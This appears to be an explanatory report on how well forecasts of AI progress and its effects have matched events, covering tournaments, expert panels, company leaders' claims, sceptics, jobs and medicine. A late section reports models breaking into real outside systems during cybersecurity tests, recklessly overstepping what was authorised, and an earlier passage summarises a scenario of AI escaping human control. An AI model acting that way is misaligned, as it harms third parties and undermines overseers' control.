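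One commenter argued that the two groups faced unequal pressures. If the worried specialists are right, they are among the most important people in history, while a superforecaster could raise an estimate from 0.1% to 2% with little personal consequence. That seems a fair point about motives, but it leaves out superforecasters' pride in their method and the harm to their reputation for level-headedness if they looked gullible. The study measured none of these motives, so we can't tell from it how much of the gap any of them explains. The differences in worldview are well documented, and bias on both sides remains a plausible explanation for some of the rest of the gap.

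### Experts and the public

In 2024, the Pew Research Center ran parallel surveys of 5,410 American adults and 1,013 AI experts, and it published the results in April 2025. Among the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years, compared with 17% of the public. Half of the public said they were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 15% of the experts. More than half of each group worried that the government would regulate AI too little.

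Experts could be more hopeful than the public because they know more about AI, because optimists are more likely to enter the field, or because they stand to gain from it personally. Pew asked mainly about everyday effects, such as those on jobs, and people whose jobs are at risk may have good reason to expect harm even if AI benefits the country as a whole. The gap therefore doesn't show that the public is catastrophizing.

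The two groups hardly differ on some questions. *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) cites a survey in which AI researchers and the American public gave the same median date, 2050, for an even chance that some AI system will have subjective experience, meaning that there is something it feels like to be that system. The 67 specialists whom Caviola and Saad surveyed also gave 2050. People with no firm basis for a date may choose 2050 because it is a round number, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it seems.

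Caviola and Saad say that their sample probably contains too many people who think conscious AI is likely or important. The same problem can distort estimates from the public. The audience at the 2026 Harvard talk had chosen to come, and its median estimate of the danger was already several times the typical AI researcher's before anyone spoke.

### Whether AI forecasters can do better

Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, such as who will win an election. The strongest are specialised systems built by start-ups, with general models such as ChatGPT and Claude about six months behind. AI forecasts are also cheap and fast, whereas a team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks.

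Questions about whether AI will turn out well are often conditional, such as whether a catastrophe would be less likely if governments slowed AI development. In a Forecasting Research Institute test about a year before Alexander wrote, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones. Researchers Alexander spoke to expected the systems to improve gradually and thought they were still behind the best superforecasters.

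Even a correct conditional forecast may not show a government what effect a policy would have. Governments might slow AI development mainly after a frightening accident. Catastrophes could then be more common in futures where they slow down than in those where they don't, even if slowing down helped. To find the policy's effect, a forecaster has to compare futures that are otherwise alike. An AI system could do this for many combinations of circumstances. Ten yes-or-no factors give 1,024 combinations, far too many for a person to forecast one by one.

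Testing such causal forecasts is hard because no one can rerun history. The institute's researchers are therefore using Freeciv, a computer game about building civilisations. They can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what happens, as often as they like. Accurate forecasts in the game would show that a system can tell causes from coincidences, at least in a world with fixed and known rules.

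AI forecasters also seem to be particularly weak at forecasting AI. According to Alexander, the best human and AI forecasters have underestimated its progress every year. In the summer of 2026, they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a set of famous unsolved math problems, by the end of the year, and it did. One miss proves little, but the misses Alexander describes are all underestimates. Some of the experts Alexander consulted doubt that this weakness exists.

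Like a superforecaster, an AI forecaster predicting outcomes in 2100 has a track record only on short-range questions, and in the 2022 tournament success on those was unrelated to how worried people were about the long run. It has also learned from human writing, including that of boosters and risk advocates, so it may repeat their errors. But it is easier to experiment on, because researchers can ask the same system about every task and occupation thousands of times, in separate conversations, and measure how much the wording alone changes its answers.

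## How recent AI forecasts compare with what happened

Most forecasts about AI's long-run effects can't be checked for decades, but many forecasts about its abilities already can be. These have tended to be underestimates, because AI has improved faster than most people expected. Forecasts of AI's effects on elections, jobs and the economy have a more mixed record.

### Tests and contests

Four of the 38 settled questions from the 2022 tournament were about how well AI would do on hard tests. The table shows the probability each group gave to the actual result, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

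| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI reaches gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Score achieved on MATH (competition mathematics problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score achieved on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score achieved on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

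Superforecasters were further off than experts on all four results. These results all reflect the same rapid improvement in language models, so they are closer to one large error than to four independent ones.

Although the participants underestimated progress in AI, they overestimated it in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, compared with forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts expected more change than the superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate about AI and less accurate about climate technology. This may be one reason the two groups scored about the same overall.

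Individual participants did no better than two simple rules, one that predicts no change and one that extends the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a great deal, but the median was still not clearly more accurate than extending the trend. Accuracy on these questions was unrelated to participants' views on long-range risk, so the experts' better record on AI doesn't show that their higher estimates of extinction risk are right.

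Sarma and colleagues describe a similar result from an earlier experiment, in which the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt collected forecasts of AI test scores between 2021 and 2023. Progress was faster than almost anything the forecasters had thought likely, and superforecasters again made the largest errors. By the second year, machine learning researchers had become better calibrated, but superforecasters still underestimated progress.

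### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began surveying AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the public every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the project, which aims to record what these groups believe about AI and why. Events have already overtaken two of the panel's short-range forecasts, and by May 2026 they had nearly caught up with a third:

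| Question | Median forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026 | 14% (experts) | 33% soon after the survey closed in December 2025 |
| Longest software task that AI completes 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | 3.4 hours (experts), 3.5 hours (superforecasters) | 3 hours 6 minutes by May 2026 |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, at the rate of late 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

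The first row comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. The experts had not expected AI to score 33% until 2030. But a reader of that article pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so each is worth almost seven percentage points, and a few lucky solutions can raise the score by as much as the experts expected over several years.

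The second row measures task length by the time a skilled person would need. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the record was 1.5 hours when that survey opened on 20 April 2026, and a new model doubled it before the survey closed three weeks later.

The superforecasters have since changed their minds more than the experts have. Panellists twice rated how large AI's impact would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, on which credit cards are a 7, electricity an 8 and agriculture a 9. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, the superforecasters' average rose from 7.50 to 7.89, and the experts' from 7.86 to 8.06. By spring 2026, the superforecasters' median date for AGI, assuming it comes this century, was 2047, three years earlier than the experts'.

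Superforecasters may also have misjudged how soon AI would rival them at forecasting. In a panel report of February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' benchmark on a test called ForecastBench by 2028. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports the institute's July announcement that AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from skilled human forecasters on that test. The February forecast could still prove right, because it was about when AI would beat the benchmark, not match it. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* also disputes the institute's summary of the February forecasts. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and de Neufville works with a company that builds AI forecasters, so both have a stake in the comparison.

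The widest review of recent forecasts is *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and joined the panel later that year. The review covers Todd's own forecasts too, which gives Todd a reason to be lenient, but most of the errors Todd admits to are forecasts that progress would be slower than it was. For example, Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026. AI had scored 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026.

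Todd gives two reasons for these errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the new trend and the older, slower one. Todd also failed to appreciate that a rise from 2% to 4% on such a test can represent as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees a two-point gain and expects another two points the next year is assuming growth follows a straight line, which is the mistake behind exponential growth bias.

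### A Millennium Prize Problem

A December 2024 survey asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize Problem. Their median answer was about 2054, as Todd reports. In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI system's solution to one of those problems, on the equations that describe fluid flow. By October AI had also solved hundreds of other important open problems.

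The panel's experts were closer, but they also expected a longer wait. They gave AI a 60% chance of solving a Millennium Prize Problem, or substantially helping to solve one, by 2040. Aigazine reports that they put the chance by 2030 at 20%. Todd put the chance by the end of 2027 at 7%.

A median of 2054 allows for a small chance of success by 2026, so one early solution alone does not prove that the researchers were biased. The low forecasts for the Olympiad, programming and revenue make bad luck a weaker explanation, although fast progress in one of these areas made fast progress in the others more likely.

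Some forecasters also gave little weight to a useful clue. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), the panel's report on AI in science, covers the answers of 277 experts and 58 superforecasters. Google DeepMind had said it was close to solving one of the problems, and the panellists who gave low odds either did not mention this or dismissed it. The company was in the best position to know how close it was, though it is reasonable to discount a company's claims about its own work.

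### The deadlines that company leaders set

The heads of AI companies are the most prominent boosters, although some of them also warn of catastrophe. Three of their best-known forecasts were due in 2025, and AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) marks all three as missed. How late the forecasts were depends on how a grader interprets them.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told the Council on Foreign Relations in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months, and essentially all of it in twelve. If he meant all code written anywhere, nothing suggests that this had happened by that September. If he meant code at Anthropic, the forecast was only slightly late by his own account, since he said in October 2025 that Claude was writing about 90% of the code for most of the company's teams. However, he had not limited the original forecast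 to Anthropic.

A correct forecast of how much code AI writes could still mislead people about how much faster programmers work. Programmers also plan, test and review, so AI writing 90% of the code would make them ten times as fast only if their other work shrank in proportion. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) compares several estimates of the actual speed-up. A study by the evaluator METR found that AI made programmers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, though METR thought this too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff reported an average of 4 times in April 2026, which may be too high because they were judging their own work.

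In January 2025 Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote that the first AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, might "join the workforce" that year and materially change what companies produce. Agents joined the workforce roughly on time, as companies began paying for coding agents in 2025. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) describes an explosion in their usefulness and popularity by spring 2026. The material change in what companies produce came later, if at all. Software companies have changed how they work, but Todd found no large effect on employment or national output by October 2026.

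Elon Musk wrote in March 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025. There is no agreed test for this. AI may have reached that level in mathematics by the autumn of 2026, but no system could yet do every kind of office work as well as the best people. On the ordinary reading of his forecast, Musk was at least a year too early.

Todd concludes that company leaders were only slightly too optimistic. People who assumed that anything a leader promised in six months would take six to eighteen months would have done well. The Ledger's verdicts look much harsher because it counts a forecast that comes true four months late as a miss, just like one that never comes true. Both ways of scoring are defensible. A four-month delay would matter to a company that hired fewer programmers because it trusted Amodei's deadline, but not to somebody preparing for the next decade.

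### Kokotajlo's two scenarios

Daniel Kokotajlo, who refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, has one of the most detailed records of any risk advocate. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared, Kokotajlo published *What 2026 Looks Like*, a year-by-year story about the future of AI. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, sorts its claims by subject:

| Mostly right | Mostly wrong |
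|---|---|
| Programs that predict text become chatbots, then reason in written notes, then act as agents | AI causes a great surge in propaganda |
| By 2023, AI earns enough to repay training costs of over $100 million | AI persuasion shifts people's political views |
| The largest training run of 2024 uses about 5×10²⁵ calculations | The internet splits into separate ideological networks |
| AI assistants become widespread by 2026 | AI censorship and personal feeds sort people into bubbles |

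The claims on the left are mostly about capability, and those on the right are about politics and culture. Kokotajlo accepts much of this assessment. He has said that propaganda increased less than he feared and that he was "probably just wrong" about persuasion. Nardo belongs to the same community of forecasters, which makes the criticism of its political forecasts more credible than the praise for its technical ones.

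*AI 2027*, which Kokotajlo and four colleagues published in April 2025, describes how AI could take over AI research and then escape human control. They were also more accurate about technology than about politics. They expected the largest AI company to be earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, and Anthropic was then earning around $65 billion. They also expected China to bring its AI laboratories under central control by the middle of 2026, but leading Chinese developers were still competing with one another.

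In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues judged that events were moving 70% to 90% as fast as in the *AI 2027* scenario, so after sixteen months reality was roughly two to five months behind it. By November they had changed their assessment. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated from a METR estimate that AI had sped up AI progress to 1.7 times its historical rate, five months earlier than in the scenario. Less than three months before, the chance of such an early speed-up had been below 4% even in their most aggressive model, so some of the people best known for expecting rapid progress had also underestimated it.

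The authors are judging their own work, and they want governments and companies to slow AI development, which gives them a reason to conclude that it is moving quickly. METR's estimate is also very uncertain. METR put the total speed-up at Anthropic at about 2, but would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3.

In April 2026, Kokotajlo moved his forecast for when AI will replace a leading company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028, and in August he moved it to November 2027. If someone can predict which way a forecaster will move next, the forecaster is not making full use of the evidence. But during 2025 Kokotajlo had moved his dates later, so these revisions do not establish a lasting bias in one direction.

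### A survey of worried forecasters

One person's record may owe a lot to luck, so a group of risk advocates is a better test. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores 421 people who made forecasts for the end of 2025. Three-quarters of them gave more than a 10% chance that machines able to do every job would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. Their median forecasts of test scores were fairly accurate:

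| Test | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research; human experts score 1) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing faults in software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |

The respondents also forecast how OpenAI would rate the dangers of its own models. They gave a 60% chance that its rating for cybersecurity would rise during 2025, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. All three rose. The forecasts have a Brier score of 0.26, slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by answering 50% every time. Although the respondents were worried about AI, their forecasts were too low. However, the ratings concern what a model might help someone do,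 not harm that anyone has suffered, and one company decided all three.

The forecasters erred in both directions on social effects. They expected the leading AI companies' combined revenue to reach a rate of $16 billion a year, but it reached $30.4 billion. They also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but only about 0.6% did. They may have assumed that other people would soon share their concern about technology.

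### Zitron and Marcus

Capability sceptics have the weakest record on recent technical progress. Ed Zitron, a public relations executive and writer, is the AI sceptic Luu has seen cited most often (*How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*). In a talk in November 2024, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company" and said that big technology companies such as Google and Microsoft no longer knew how to grow. Between 2023 and 2025, Meta's revenue rose by 49%, Microsoft's by 34% and that of Google's parent company by 31%. All three were still growing by at least 18% a year in the first half of 2026.

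Luu accepts that Meta could still decline, but thinks Zitron's reasoning was wrong as well as the conclusion. Zitron relied on an outside firm's estimate of visits to Facebook, though Meta's own figures showed no lasting fall. Even if Google's search engine had been in trouble, YouTube and the cloud business could have kept Google growing.

A sceptic could be wrong about that forecast and still be right about AI, because the forecast was about companies' finances. But Zitron's technical claims have also failed. A forum comment by simianwords quotes a 2024 article in which Zitron saw no sign that the design behind today's language models could do "significantly more than it currently does". Models of that general kind have since reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad and solved hundreds of open problems in mathematics.

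Gary Marcus published the essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" in March 2022. The wiki page *Talk:AI predictions* lists two follow-ups from 2024, one of which argued that language models were reaching diminishing returns. These were wrong as forecasts of what AI would be able to do. According to Todd, former Google head Eric Schmidt was one of the few people who in July 2025 predicted the coming advances in mathematics, and Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

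Marcus has been more accurate about reliability. He has long argued that language models will keep inventing facts, and they still do. In January 2025 he predicted that companies would hype AI agents all year but that the agents would be far from reliable outside narrow uses. That was closer to the truth than a literal reading of Altman's forecast that month. Marcus also has an unsettled bet with the policy researcher Miles Brundage about whether AI will be able to do at least eight of ten difficult tasks by the end of 2027.

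### Elections and persuasion

Wise found that predictions of a technology's effects were less accurate than predictions of the technology itself, and AI forecasts have followed that pattern so far. In January 2024, the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report* ranked false information as the most severe global risk of the next two years and warned that AI-generated content could disrupt elections in many countries.

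People used AI to try to deceive voters in 2024, but obvious deception was rarer than many had feared. In January, thousands of New Hampshire voters received calls in which a copy of President Joe Biden's voice discouraged them from voting in a primary election. In *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) found that half of the cases involved no intention to deceive, and that people could have produced the deceptive ones cheaply without AI. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the election-related and political misinformation that its fact-checkers identified around major elections that year. Both counts leave out fakes that nobody detected, so they don't show that AI had no influence.

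Forecasters who expected AI to become persuasive may have been right that it could change people's minds but wrong about how it would be used. *Persuading voters using human–AI dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025) reports an experiment in which Americans talked to a chatbot before the 2024 presidential election. A chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, several times the usual effect of a political advertisement. But the participants had agreed to take part, whereas a campaign would first have to persuade millions of people to talk politics with its chatbot.

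### Jobs and growth

In May 2025 Amodei told Axios that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, according to HRD America. The forecast period runs until 2030, but none of the predicted rise had appeared after eighteen months.

Fortune reported that Goldman Sachs had counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers dismiss roughly 1.7 million people in a typical month. Goldman also estimated that data centre construction had added 319,000 jobs above the earlier trend. The layoff count may be too high, because companies may blame AI for cuts they would have made anyway, or too low, because some may stop hiring instead of dismissing anyone.

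AI seems most likely to have affected entry-level hiring. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that people with a year of experience or less made up 7% of new hires at 15 leading technology companies in late 2025, compared with 15% in 2023. The experts on its panel expected the share to stay near 7% until 2040. Some panellists attributed the low share to AI and others to the wider economy, and the hiring figures alone aren't enough to separate the two causes.

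Growth forecasts are harder to score because most of them cover a decade. In 2023 Goldman Sachs estimated that generative AI could raise world output by 7% over ten years. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu calculated that AI would raise US productivity by no more than 0.66% over a similar period. Neither forecast period ends until the 2030s. Todd finds that AI has had no large effect on output so far, as he and most other forecasters had expected.

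AI companies' revenue has surged, but the $100 billion a year that OpenAI and Anthropic were earning in July 2026 is less than a tenth of one percent of the world economy. A forecaster could therefore have badly underestimated revenue and still have been right that the economy would hardly change. So far, the people who expected AI to have little effect on the economy have been more accurate than the boosters and risk advocates who expected rapid upheaval.

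### Medicine

In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton, now a leading voice warning about AI risks, made an optimistic forecast about AI in medicine. He said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would clearly read scans better than radiologists within five years. AI Forecast Ledger marks this forecast as missed and cites figures showing that the number of US radiologists rose by 17.3%, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023.

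The number of radiologists is a poor test of whether AI can read scans well, because radiologists do other work and demand for scans has grown. AI has become useful for reading scans, the task Hinton had in mind. In a Swedish trial of routine breast screening in about 106,000 women, screening with AI support detected 29% more cancers than screening without it and reduced radiologists' reading workload by 44% (Hernström et al., 2025). Hinton expected the capability too soon and was wrong about its effect, since AI has so far helped an understaffed profession instead of replacing it.

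The largest medical promises remain untested. In an October 2024 essay, Amodei suggested that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of biological progress into five to ten. That period begins only once such AI exists, so there is no calendar date by which the forecast could be proved wrong. Better breast screening is evidence that AI can improve medicine, but it is weak evidence about whether AI will cure most diseases.

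### Agents that went beyond their instructions

One general warning from risk advocates has come true. In 2016, Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues argued in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* that a system pursuing the goal people gave it might do harm its designers never intended. For years, the evidence came mostly from simple games and laboratory tests.

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic concluded that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It judged the behaviour itself to be misaligned, meaning out of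 line with what the developers intended, and did not blame the configuration mistake alone.

This supports the claim that capable agents may go beyond what people have authorised. It is much weaker evidence that they will seek power for their own purposes, because the models were carrying out assigned tasks and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in these four cases. Someone who thinks AI is controllable can point out that Anthropic found and published the problem. Someone worried about AI risk can reply that a more capable system might do far more damage before anyone noticed.

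### Why accurate capability forecasts do not settle the dispute

Most of these results come from about two years in which a single trend, the improvement of language models, sped up. Someone who predicted that every milestone would arrive sooner than most people expected would have looked like an excellent forecaster. The same habit would have failed for hydrogen and carbon capture, and it would fail for AI if progress slowed.

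Famous forecasts are also a biased sample. The AI Forecast Ledger collects "the loudest" predictions, and only one of the five it had settled by September 2026 had come true. Bold claims attract attention and are more likely than cautious ones to be wrong, so this 20% hit rate cannot be generalized to all boosters or risk advocates. A yes-or-no verdict can also misrepresent a forecast. The Ledger credits the one success to Eliezer Yudkowsky, who bet that AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025. But Yudkowsky had not predicted that AI would win. He had put the chance at a little over 16%, and he deserves credit for giving a higher figure than the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, who put it at 8%.

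Suppose a booster and a risk advocate had each given fast progress an 80% chance, and a capability sceptic had given it 20%. After seeing fast progress, someone who began with equal confidence in all three should put about 44% on the booster's view, 44% on the risk advocate's and 11% on the sceptic's. The evidence favours each of the first two over the sceptic by four to one, but it doesn't favour either over the other, because both gave fast progress the same chance. To separate them, a reader needs their forecasts on questions where they disagreed, such as how often agents will ignore their instructions, whether developers can correct this, and how governments will respond.

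Nardo argues that political questions will increasingly determine how AI turns out, and that extrapolating trends cannot answer them. Examples include whether the United States and China will negotiate or race, and how the public will react to a serious accident. Nardo also notes that Kokotajlo's 2021 story described a single future, while *AI 2027* had two endings, although it took far longer to produce and covered only the next two years.

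The next large set of tournament questions resolves in 2030. On one of them, the superforecasters gave a 1% chance, and the experts a 9% chance, that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by then that AGI exists.
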